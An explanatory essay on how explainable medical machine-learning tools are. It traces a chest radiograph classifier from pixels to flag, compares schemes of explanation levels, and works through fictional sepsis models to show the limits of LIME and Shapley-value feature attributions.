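# How far the decisions of machine-learning medical tools can be explained, and at what level

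## What is hidden inside a medical machine-learning tool?

A medical machine-learning tool is a computer program that turns patient data, such as an image or a set of laboratory values, into a probable diagnosis, a risk score or an alarm. Developers choose a mathematical model with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. They then train it on past cases paired with the correct answers, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to those answers. Programmers do not write the decision rules themselves. Many such tools are deep neural networks, which calculate in layers, each working on the numbers from the previous one.

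Doctors and patients often want to know why a tool gave its output. Anyone who has the tool's file can read every weight and every intermediate number, so the usual complaint that nobody can tell them because the tool is a "black box" is a little misleading. There are particular points where people can no longer understand what the tool is doing, and following a single chest radiograph from start to finish is enough to show where.

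### One radiograph, from pixels to flag

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) describe a common type of classifier. They trained DenseNet-121, a neural network with 121 layers, on a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Each image has labels for 14 findings, including oedema (fluid in the lungs), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' written reports, so some labels are wrong, and nobody knows exactly which ones.

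Training started from weights learned earlier from everyday photographs. The procedure then took 32 radiographs at a time, compared the network's outputs with the labels, and shifted the weights slightly in the direction that reduced the error. One pass through the 76,491 training images required about 2,400 of these adjustments, and the researchers trained the whole network for twelve passes. *Parallel Training Using a CNN-DNN Architecture for Accelerated Development of Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports 7,155,266 weights for a DenseNet-121 adapted to CT scans, and the radiograph version is of similar size.

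When a new radiograph arrives, software shrinks it to a grid of 320 by 320 grey values, which is 102,400 numbers. Everything about this step is known, including that it removes detail finer than the grid before the network starts.

The layers then turn the grey values into a much coarser grid, 10 by 10, with 1,024 numbers at each position. By coincidence that is again 102,400 numbers, but they no longer stand for brightness. Each of the 1,024 is a feature, a quantity that proved useful during training for telling the findings apart. An engineer can print the value of any feature at any position but cannot in general say what the feature stands for, and this is most of what is unknown about the classifier. Feature 517, for example, might respond to the edge of a rib, to a catheter, to the exposure settings of one machine, or to a mixture that has no name in anatomy.

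After that the arithmetic becomes simple again. The network averages each feature over the 100 positions and adds the averages up, with a separate set of weights for each finding:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

Here a₁ is the average of the first feature, w₁ is its weight for, say, oedema, and b is a constant. A final function converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. This step can be inspected directly. One can list exactly which features raised the oedema score on this image, by how much, and from which of the 100 positions. Many tools display heatmaps made from these position data. But the list identifies the features only by labels such as "feature 517" and "feature 22", which mean nothing to a radiologist.

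A score of 0.3 usually doesn't mean a 30% chance of disease. Chapagai and colleagues, for instance, weighted positive examples up to eight times as heavily as negative ones during training because the findings are rare, which pushes scores above the true frequencies. A threshold turns a score into a finding, and each finding has its own threshold. *ModaLens* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text), used a chest X-ray classifier whose thresholds ranged from 0.053 for pneumothorax to 0.327 for lung opacity.

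Some software then rescales the score so that the threshold always lands on 0.5. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open library of chest X-ray classifiers, divides a score x at or below the threshold t by 2t, and converts a score above it to 1 − (1 − x)/(2(1 − t)). With thresholds like those in *ModaLens*, a raw score of 0.10 becomes about 0.52 for pneumothorax, which is flagged, and about 0.15 for lung opacity, which is not. A clinician who sees 0.52 on the screen could easily think it means the patient has about an even chance of having pneumothorax.

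People set the thresholds using formulas they can state in full. Chapagai and colleagues chose the value that gave the best F1 on a held-back part of the training data. F1 balances the share of flags that are right against the share of true cases that are flagged. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) uses the same criterion, while TorchXRayVision maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. None of these formulas includes a doctor's judgement of how bad a missed pneumothorax is compared with a false alarm.

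Even a threshold that everyone can read may behave in unexpected ways. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their classifier to radiographs from Stanford Hospital, its sensitivity for oedema (the share of true cases it flagged) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which means it flagged one of the 121 positive radiographs. Yet its AUROC, the chance that a random case with oedema scores above a random one without, was still 0.83. The classifier still ranked the patients fairly well, but nearly all of those with oedema scored below the threshold. Finding this fault required labelled cases from the new hospital, but no understanding of the classifier's internal features. The researchers advise re-tuning the thresholds on a local sample.

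In the last step, the clinician may respond to a flag with a second look, a CT scan or nothing. Flags ought to be read with some suspicion, because only 36% of the classifier's flags at the NIH agreed with the labels, though the noisy labels probably make that figure too low. At the two external sites, 53% and 43% agreed. Chapagai and colleagues ran no study with readers, so it is unknown how radiologists would act on such flags.

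### What full disclosure leaves over

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Burrell gave several reasons why an algorithm can be opaque. The owner may keep it secret, the person looking at it may lack the technical training to read it, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring apply these reasons to medicine in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025).

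Secrecy is no obstacle to understanding the radiograph classifier. Chapagai and colleagues released the code, the trained weights and the thresholds, and the training images are public. Where a tool is secret, that is a matter for contracts and law. Most clinicians and nearly all patients lack the technical knowledge to understand the released material, but they can ask an engineer. The engineer can't follow the model either, because it is too large and complex. Of Burrell's three reasons for opacity, only this complexity remains after full disclosure to an expert, so it is the one that explanation methods have to deal with.

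*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. For the radiograph, the inference question is why the image scored high for oedema, and the training question is why the network developed feature 517.

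Søgaard also looks for the causes of opacity by taking a model that everybody finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a handful of nested if-then rules), adding one suspect property, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. Non-linear arithmetic doesn't make it opaque, because decision trees are already non-linear. Continuous values don't either. A million nested rules do, because nobody can remember them all, so size alone is enough for inference-opacity. Shrinking the network has limited benefit because, although some methods can remove 95% of the weights with little loss of accuracy, a model with a million weights would still have 50,000.

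He gives another cause for training-opacity, which is that networks learn from small batches of data and the result depends on the order of the batches. Two identical networks that get the same cases in a different order end up influenced by different cases. Anyone with a complete record of the training could in principle trace those influences. Such a record is nearly attainable for the radiograph classifier, given public data and fixed random seeds, but it would hold about 200 billion small changes to individual weights, so complexity would again be an obstacle.

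Other philosophers say that a network is opaque because its internal features have no inherent meaning. Søgaard answers that science is full of compound quantities, such as mass, which is the product of volume and density and which nobody finds mysterious. He argues that a feature becomes hard to grasp only when it combines too many inputs in too complex a way, which is still a problem of size, but he concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity. His answer also seems less convincing for the 1,024 features of the radiograph network than for mass, which has a name, a unit and a use outside the equation. A shorter summary of the model would solve the problem if size is the only cause, but if unnamed features are a separate problem, somebody has to find out what they mean.

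### Explanations, and what they have to be true to

Most explanation methods in use are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after training without changing the model. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example with a curve showing how predicted risk changes with age across all patients. A local explanation describes one output, for example by listing what raised a particular patient's score. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc methods but grant that they approximate the model's reasoning rather than replicate it.

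An explanation can therefore convince people even if it is false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, take both notions from Jacovi and Goldberg, and also distinguish between the evidence someone extracts from a model and how someone interprets it.

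Rizzo and colleagues give the example of attention weights, numbers inside many modern networks that set how much each part of the input counts in a later step of the calculation. Researchers commonly took a large attention weight as a sign that this part of the input was important to the output. That interpretation was plausible, but they report that later work disproved it. Although the weights did come from the model, a user who believed the interpretation would have misunderstood how the model works.

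A tool's output also doesn't show why the tool produced it. Rizzo and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. It could rely on the animals' stripes and gills or on the savannah and river in the background, and its answers on ordinary pictures would be the same.

This matters for how one measures an explanation. Søgaard treats the explaining of a network as a kind of summarising, and writes the task as a quantity to make as small as possible:

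disagreement between summary and model + λ × size of the summary

The number λ sets how much weight brevity gets. As it increases, the summary becomes easier to read but departs further from the model, and as it decreases, the summary grows back towards the model's own size. The formula's first term compares only outputs, so a short summary could agree with the network on every test image and still rely on the river where the network relies on the gills. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns the causal chain inside the model, so agreement of outputs is necessary for it but not sufficient.

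The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. Hatherley and colleagues reply that approximate explanations can still be useful, and that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements either. This is a fair defence of the usefulness of approximations, but the part of the model they leave out remains unknown.

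What remains unknown about a model's decision procedure after someone has applied explanation methods to it can be called residual opacity. This is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Residual opacity has no unit, and its extent depends on the methods applied and on the person asking.

Even a complete explanation of what produced an output would not settle whether to believe it, because that takes a justification, meaning good grounds for accepting the output. Søgaard illustrates the difference with a doctor, Mary, who by chance has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. Eric comes to her with shallow breathing at night and bushy eyebrows, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea because of the eyebrows. "She went by his eyebrows" is a faithful explanation of her diagnosis but does not justify it, though Eric may still have sleep apnoea.

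Rizzo and colleagues cite a similar case in machines, an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them. Radiograph classifiers can likewise pick up marks of a particular hospital or imaging method. If a classifier flags pneumonia because of traces left by one ward's equipment, a faithful explanation is useful because it gives the radiologist a reason to distrust the flag. An unfaithful explanation that pointed to the lower left lung would look much better but do harm.

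Søgaard points out that Mary herself may not know about the eyebrows, and that no one can print out what went on in her head, whereas every step of a network's calculation can be printed. In that respect, the network is less opaque than Mary. The only problem is that the printout is useless until someone shortens it, and shortening it can introduce errors.

Whether a medical model is explainable therefore depends on which part of its procedure someone can explain, to whom, and how anyone would know that the explanation is true. A radiologist looking at one flag on the screen needs a different explanation from an engineer looking for a fault. What each can get depends on whether the explanation covers the whole tool, its weights and internal features, its inputs, or a single case.

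## At which levels can its decisions be explained?

Suppose the radiograph classifier gives one patient's image an oedema score of 0.41, above the threshold of 0.30, and a flag appears on the radiologist's screen. Both numbers are fictional, but the classifier is the one trained on the NIH images. Someone who asks why the flag appeared could get at least four true answers.

The whole-tool level covers what the developers trained the tool to predict, which data they used, how they tested it and where they set the threshold. Here, the only information specific to the patient is the score, which was above the threshold that gave the best F1. Because the training labels came from written reports, the flag means that the image resembles images whose reports mentioned oedema. Only 36% of the classifier's flags at the NIH agreed with the labels.

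At the internal level, the explanation consists of the model's weights and the features it computes between input and output. An engineer can list the features that raised the oedema score most, such as feature 517, and look at the images that activate them most strongly. The engineer might also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal activations as a few active features, each of which may have a meaning that people can name. If feature 517 turned out to respond to haze around the blood vessels, a radiologist could understand what it contributed to the score.

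At the feature level, the explanation is how much each input contributed to the output. Engineers also use "feature" for quantities inside the network, but in "feature level" it means only the inputs, here the 102,400 grey values. A feature attribution method gives each input a number for its contribution, and for an image, software draws these numbers as a heatmap. For this patient, the strongest colours might lie over the middle of both lungs.

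A case-level explanation covers why this patient got this output. The software might show the three most similar training images, two of them labelled as oedema. It might produce a slightly altered version of the radiograph that scores 0.22 and so is not flagged. Or a vision-language model might write that widened vessels and hazy lung bases suggest fluid.

| Level | Question | Usual method | Who can use the answer | What stays hidden |
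|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | What does the output mean, and how often is it right? | Documents on the labels, training data, tests and threshold | Hospitals, regulators, clinicians, and patients in outline | How the network gets from the image to the score |
| Internal | What does the network compute on the way to the score? | Inspection of weights and activations, sparse autoencoders | Engineers and researchers | What the unnamed features stand for |
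| Feature | Which inputs raised or lowered the score? | Feature attribution, including heatmaps | Engineers looking for faults, clinicians who know the inputs | What the network made of those inputs |
| Case | Why did this patient get this output? | Comparison cases, changed inputs, written rationales | Clinicians and patients | The general rule, and often whether the account matches the calculation |

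### One patient or all patients

The levels differ in what they describe, which may be the tool, an internal feature, an input or a patient. Explanations also differ in scope, meaning how many cases they cover, and level and scope are easy to confuse. For example, a heatmap made for one patient covers a single case, but it describes that case only in terms of pixels, so it is an explanation at the level of the input rather than the patient.

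A global explanation built from heatmaps covers many patients, but it is still about pixels. *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI* (Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues, 2024) defines a global explanation as a summary of all the local explanations for a validation dataset. If z₁, z₂, …, zₙ are the heatmaps for n images, the global explanation is R(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ), where R is some method of condensing them, such as extracting the main patterns in how they vary.

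Explanations at the internal level can also cover one case or many. An engineer can list the features that raised one patient's score or describe what feature 517 responds to across all images. The case level fits this scheme less neatly because it covers only one case by definition and is hard to separate from the feature level. For example, "Clearer lung bases would have prevented the flag" is about one patient, but it also names a part of the input.

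### How others have drawn the levels

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of its algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

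Creel claims that one can have each of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, knew which model they wanted to calculate, but they found coding errors that their field had missed only when they ran it in two standard cosmology packages and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal that this happened. Someone who has a neural network's weights can trace an image through the layers neuron by neuron and still be unable to state the rule that the network has learned. Creel uses this last example to argue against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who expected that breaking a computation into acceptable steps would also yield an understanding of the whole.

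Creel's claim of full independence is harder to accept for structural transparency, which she defines as knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. It is difficult to see how anyone could know this without knowing the algorithm. The neural network does show that people can trace a calculation without understanding it, as with the radiograph classifier. People do understand the rule by which that classifier *learned*, and Creel advises distinguishing the learning algorithm from the learned one.

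An older scheme comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In 1982 he proposed three levels for understanding any information-processing system: computational (which problem it solves), algorithmic (which representations and steps it uses) and implementational (which physical parts carry them out). *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) turns these levels into questions about a machine-learning system. "What does it do?" and "why does it do that?" belong to the computational level, "how?" to the algorithmic level and "where?" to the implementational level.

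In Zednik's special sense of "why", explaining why a classifier behaves as it does means showing which regularity in the world its behaviour tracks. This requires looking at the world rather than inside the machine. The classifier's behaviour is a function f from grey values to scores. One regularity in the world, f′, is the relation between what a radiograph looks like and whether the lungs contain fluid. Zednik's example of a failure is a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on sunny days. He calls the story probably apocryphal, though other authors tell it as fact.

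He then matches the questions to the people who need them answered, using roles that Tomsett and colleagues had defined. His example is a bank's loan software. In a hospital, the radiographer who feeds in the image needs to know what goes in and what comes out. The radiologist who acts on the flag, the patient and the regulator need to know why. So do past patients whose images are in the training data, at least to the extent of learning which facts about them the system holds. Developers need to know how the system works so that they can repair it. If it runs on special hardware, they sometimes need to know where as well. Patients may also care where a company stores their images, because privacy law differs between countries.

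This matching is sensible, but it rests on what each role seems to require rather than on studies of people at work. Zednik first assigns why-questions to regulators, but in his conclusion he assigns them how-questions. He also sets aside differences between people in the same role. A radiologist who helps to choose software for the department will have different questions from one reading images on a night shift.

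Computer scientists have tended to sort explanations by the technical task. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe four problems, which they define for an opaque model b and a dataset D:

- Model explanation: find an understandable model c that imitates b on all cases, such as a small decision tree that gives nearly the same flags.
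- Outcome explanation: find an understandable model c that imitates b well enough to explain one output.
- Inspection: produce a picture or text that shows some property of b, such as a curve of predicted risk against age, without building a substitute for b.
- Transparent box design: train an understandable model directly on D, so that there is no b to explain.

They measure the imitation by its fidelity, which is how well c's outputs agree with b's. Accuracy is how well a model's outputs agree with the true answers. A set of rules that gives the same result as the radiograph classifier on 95 of 100 images has a fidelity of 0.95, even if the classifier is wrong on half of the images. Fidelity in this sense compares only outputs, so high fidelity does not establish faithfulness.

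Classifying one method under each scheme makes the differences between the schemes clearer. The widely used method LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs for inputs similar to one patient's data. In Creel's example, it gives a doctor the short list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. This is an outcome explanation under Guidotti and colleagues' definitions. Zednik places LIME at the computational level, where it helps answer what- and why-questions. Creel counts it as functional transparency for that one decision, although she grants that the diagnostic system never builds such a linear model. LIME belongs to the feature level of the four-level scheme, with a scope of one case.

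Even people who use the same scheme can classify methods differently. Zednik puts the search for feature detectors, units in a network that respond to one recognisable thing, mainly at Marr's algorithmic level, because for him implementation means hardware. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put artificial neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementational level. The internal level of the four-level scheme covers both, which avoids the dispute without settling it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) treats Zachary Lipton's categories as roughly a modern version of Marr's. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) restates the four problems from the 2018 survey but regroups the methods by type of data, which is more convenient for someone looking for a method to use on images,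 for example.

Still, Creel and Zednik agree that a printout of weights explains very little to most people, and Guidotti and colleagues also look for something a person can understand. They disagree more about what lies outside the model. Zednik's why-questions cover the world the data came from, and Creel's run transparency covers the data themselves. The four problems that Guidotti and colleagues define take the dataset's labels as given, which is a serious omission in medicine.

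### When the label itself is opaque

Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen (2021), in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*, examine programs that detect acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, in intensive care. AKI has a widely accepted definition, the 2012 KDIGO criteria, based on urine output and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The criteria compare a patient's creatinine with a baseline, for which a program may use a value from before the hospital stay, a back-calculated value, the lowest value from the current stay before intensive care, the last value before intensive care, or a value from blood drawn in intensive care. For urine, it may use the total over 12 hours or hourly measurements.

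The choice of baseline can determine whether a program reports AKI. Suppose a program reports it when creatinine reaches 1.5 times the baseline, and a patient's creatinine was 90 micromoles per litre a year ago, was 120 when she arrived in intensive care, and is 150 today. The program would report AKI if it used last year's value as the baseline, because today's is 1.67 times as high, but not if it used the value on arrival, because today's is only 1.25 times as high.

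Pierce and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 44 different interpretations of the definition in publications on automated detection. Most of the studies (95%) used only creatinine, which is easy to get from a laboratory database, and left out urine output, which is more informative about prognosis. Small differences in how developers turn the criteria into code substantially affect how many patients get the label and how closely the label is associated with death, even when every version complies with the definition.

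They call this a semantic black box, to distinguish it from a mathematical one (the user doesn't know how the input leads to the output) and a logical one (the user doesn't know what reasoning the program follows). The semantic black box would remain even if an engineer understood all of a network's weights and internal features. If the network predicts AKI a day ahead, the engineer could explain exactly how it arrives at "AKI" but not which definition of AKI it predicts. The network learns from labels assigned to past patients under a particular rule, and its weights don't record the baseline used in that rule.

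The consequences can be grave. Pierce and colleagues imagine a patient who has said she doesn't want dialysis. Staff change her do-not-resuscitate status after an AKI alert. The change would be defensible if the label meant she was about to need dialysis, but outrageous if it meant a temporary drop in urine output. They also point out that poorer patients are less likely to have earlier blood tests on record. A program may then use a different baseline for them, and nobody at the bedside will notice. Pierce and colleagues are describing what could happen, not reporting cases of harm, but their arguments follow quite directly from how the programs work.

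Pierce and colleagues doubt that a single sharper definition of AKI would help, because existing studies used many different ones. They see human expertise as the only solution. This seems too pessimistic about the opacity itself. A developer could print the baseline and the urine rule beside the alert in two lines, which nobody can do for seven million weights. The clinician would still have to judge which studies apply to AKI defined that way, but would at least know what the program had reported.

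The oedema flag has a milder form of the same problem. It refers to what radiologists wrote, and a radiologist may leave slight oedema out of a report because everyone on the ward already knows about it.

### Is one level the right one?

Some critics of explanation methods write as if only one level counted. Humphreys wanted the steps of the computation, and Rudin's objection to approximate explanations implies that anything short of the model's own calculation is second-best. But Hatherley and colleagues reject the "silver bullet" thesis that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution. Zednik also describes many black box problems, and Creel advises choosing the kind of transparency that the task requires.

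Different faults in the radiograph classifier can need explanations at different levels. When it missed 120 of 121 cases of oedema at Stanford, the useful explanation was that its threshold didn't suit the new hospital, which is a fact about the whole tool. Heatmaps of the missed cases might well have shown the network responding to the lungs, as it should. But if the classifier had learned to recognise the portable machines that hospitals use for very sick patients, the threshold would not have explained its errors, and someone would have had to examine the inputs or the internal features.

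Research on language models makes a surprisingly strong case for explaining decisions at the whole-tool level. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. The likely reason is that developers train such models to predict the next piece of text, and 30 is more common in text than 29. This explanation requires no knowledge of the weights, but it accounts for a pattern over many answers and can't show what went wrong inside the model on a particular occasion.

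More detail can even make a network's behavior harder to explain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies small networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier analyses of their circuits had disagreed about how the networks do this. The paper reports a single abstract algorithm that fits the networks despite their different circuits. A researcher who looked only at the circuits would have concluded that the networks had little in common. However, clock arithmetic has an exact mathematical description, and a similar summary may not exist for reading radiographs.

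Mamalakis and colleagues propose choosing the level of explanation according to the task. Their criteria are how much experts disagree (measured as 1 − κ, where κ is a standard score for agreement between raters), whether people with different experience also agree, and how complex the data are. If disagreement among equally experienced experts is no more than 0.05, the other conditions hold and the output is easy to understand, Mamalakis and colleagues see no need to explain the model's internal workings. They call for local explanations when disagreement is slightly higher, and for both local and global explanations when it is above about 0.15. This approach is practical, but agreement among doctors is evidence about the diagnosis, not about how the model reaches it. For example, radiologists can all agree on which patients have pneumonia while the classifier relies on marks that one ward's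 equipment leaves on the images.

Leaving the choice to the user also has a drawback, because people may not ask for what would help them. A radiologist looking at a flag naturally wants to know why *this* patient has one, but it might be more useful to know that most of the classifier's flags disagree with the labels. That fact belongs to the whole-tool level. So do what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover how a company designed and checked its product.

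An explanation must be true at whichever level it is given. Explanations of the same flag at different levels describe the same calculation, so researchers can check whether they contradict each other. If a heatmap highlights the lungs, but switching off every internal feature that responds to the lungs does not change the oedema score, then either the heatmap is misleading or the engineer has misread the features.

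## What does a ranking of important features leave unexplained?

Feature attributions are easiest to read when a tool has a few named inputs instead of 102,400 grey values. A fictional sepsis alarm might show a risk of 50% and list two reasons below it, high lactate (+20) and low blood pressure (+20). Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites real uses of such lists in intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and cancer prognosis. The numbers leave out a lot of what the model did because of how software calculates them. Two of the best-known methods for calculating them are LIME and Shapley values.

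### LIME: a simple formula around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs no access to the model's weights, only the ability to run the model many times. For one patient it works like this:

1. The software describes the patient by components that are either present or absent, such as "lactate is high". For an image, the components are patches of similar pixels, and greying out a patch makes it absent.
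2. It makes many altered copies of the patient, each with a random selection of components switched off.
3. It runs the model f on every copy z and records the output f(z).
4. It gives each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the patient. With a small σ, only close copies count.
5. It looks for a simple formula g, made up of a constant plus one number for each component present. The best g has the smallest total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² while using no more than, say, ten components.

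The numbers in g are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, computing them took under three seconds on a laptop for a model of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's output curves sharply even close to the patient, a formula that only adds things up may not follow it. They suggest measuring how well the formula, g, fits the copies and showing the result to the user. The components may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no list of patches can express.

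### Shapley values: an average over all orders

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP method on it. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's output and a base value. The Shapley value of input i is

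φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain i. The terms mean the following:

- n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group S.
- v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and all the others are absent.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the output when input i joins the group.
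- The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The sign "!" means multiplying all whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.

The Shapley value of input i is the average change that i makes to the output when one adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. Two inputs have two orders, so each order counts for half. Twenty inputs form 1,048,576 groups, so software usually works from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's fitting step gives exactly the Shapley values if one replaces its closeness weights with particular weights that depend only on how many components are present.

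The justification for using Shapley values is that only they have three properties together. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and the base. An absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every setting, its Shapley value doesn't fall. These are sensible rules for dividing credit among inputs, but none of them requires the values to show what would happen if one input changed.

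### Three models with one explanation

Suppose three fictional models start from a base risk of 10%. Model A adds 40 percentage points only if the patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure. Model B adds 20 points for each. Model C adds 40 points if the patient has at least one.

| Patient has | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| High lactate only | 10% | 30% | 50% |
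| Low blood pressure only | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose we compare a patient who has both high lactate and low blood pressure with a patient who has neither, so that "absent" means "normal". In model A, low blood pressure adds nothing if it enters first, because the risk stays at 10%. If it enters second, it raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so its average contribution is 20 percentage points. In model B, it adds 20 points in either order. In model C, it adds 40 points if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, which again averages 20. The same holds for high lactate, so all three models produce the list "high lactate +20, low blood pressure +20".

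Suppose the staff correct the patient's blood pressure and enter the new value. The predicted risk falls from 50% to 10% in model A and to 30% in model B, but stays at 50% in model C. If the alarm threshold is 25%, the alarm stops only in model A. A doctor who takes the "+20" for blood pressure to mean that correcting it lowers the risk by 20 points is right about model B and wrong about the other two. If she follows the score, she will stop treating under model A and go on to look for the cause of the high lactate under model B.

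A ranking of important features concerns the model's output, but even a complete understanding of the model would not show whether treatment lowers the patient's real risk. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that people often confuse what affects the output with what affects the risk, because most attribution methods measure associations and not the effects of an intervention.

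The calculation is correct, since 20 is the average. But describing each model takes four numbers, one for each row of the table, and the explanation has only three, which are the base and the two contributions. It leaves out the interaction, which is how much the effect of one input depends on the other. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a model can have over a million different outputs, but the explanation has only 21 numbers.

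LIME can do a little better here, depending on σ. If the software tries all four combinations equally often and weights them equally, both findings get 20 in every model. If each switched-off component halves a copy's weight, they get 26.7 each in model A, 20 in B and 13.3 in C. As σ shrinks, the numbers approach 40, 20 and 0, the points that correcting the blood pressure takes off in each model. But then the two entries for model A add up to 80 points when there are only 40 to explain, and in model C the only two findings that raised the score both get 0. In models A and C, one number per input can either divide up the 40 points or predict the effect of a change, but not both.

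A user could also spot the problem by checking how closely LIME's formula fits each model. With equal weights, the best formula for model A gives 40, 20, 20 and 0 where the model gives 50, 10, 10 and 10, while the best formula for model B fits perfectly. A user who sees only the ranked list doesn't learn this.

Another option is to credit groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that grouped attributions can work for these functions. In model A, the entry "lactate and blood pressure together: +40" would be more informative than two entries of 20. However, someone still has to find the right groups among very many possible ones.

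### An input that the model never reads

Suppose each patient has blood pressure measured by both an arm cuff and a sensor in an artery, and that in all past data the two agree on whether the pressure is low. Model D uses only the arterial reading. It outputs 50% if the pressure is low and 10% if it isn't. One patient in ten has low pressure, so the average output is 14%, and the output for a patient with low pressure is 36 points above average. How many of those points should be attributed to the cuff reading?

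How much credit each blood-pressure reading gets depends on how the software fills in a missing input. If it uses values from patients in general, knowing only the cuff reading leaves the average output at 14%. The cuff adds nothing whether it enters first or second, so it gets 0 points and the arterial sensor gets 36. If the software uses values only from patients who match the known reading, the cuff reading alone raises the output to 50%, because everyone with a low cuff reading also has a low arterial reading. Whichever reading enters first then gets all 36 points, so each gets 18 when averaged over both orders.

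*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows the second outcome in a linear model, where an input with a weight of zero scores as high as one that the model uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second method, then approximate it by the first, assuming that the inputs are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was the right method, and that attempts to improve SHAP by removing it made things worse. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) find in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the versions give such different results that the proof of a unique solution becomes meaningless.

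Janzing and colleagues seem right if the aim is to find out which inputs the model uses. Giving the cuff half the credit could even be dangerous. If the arterial sensor is blocked and shows a normal pressure, model D's score drops to 10% whatever the cuff shows, but a doctor who remembers "+18" for the cuff would expect the cuff reading to offer some protection. However, filling in missing values from patients in general means running the model on people with a low cuff reading and a normal arterial one. No such person is in the data, and a complex network's output for an impossible patient may be more or less arbitrary.

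Using a single reference patient, as in the comparison of models A, B and C, is simpler, but someone still has to choose that patient. Software sometimes uses zero for every input, but no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. If the reference is an average patient, someone of average height and weight gets an attribution of zero for both, however much the model relies on them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Because "+18" means little without this information, a hospital could reasonably ask a vendor for it.

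### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result that extends well beyond models built like A to D. It covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight path from a reference case to the patient.

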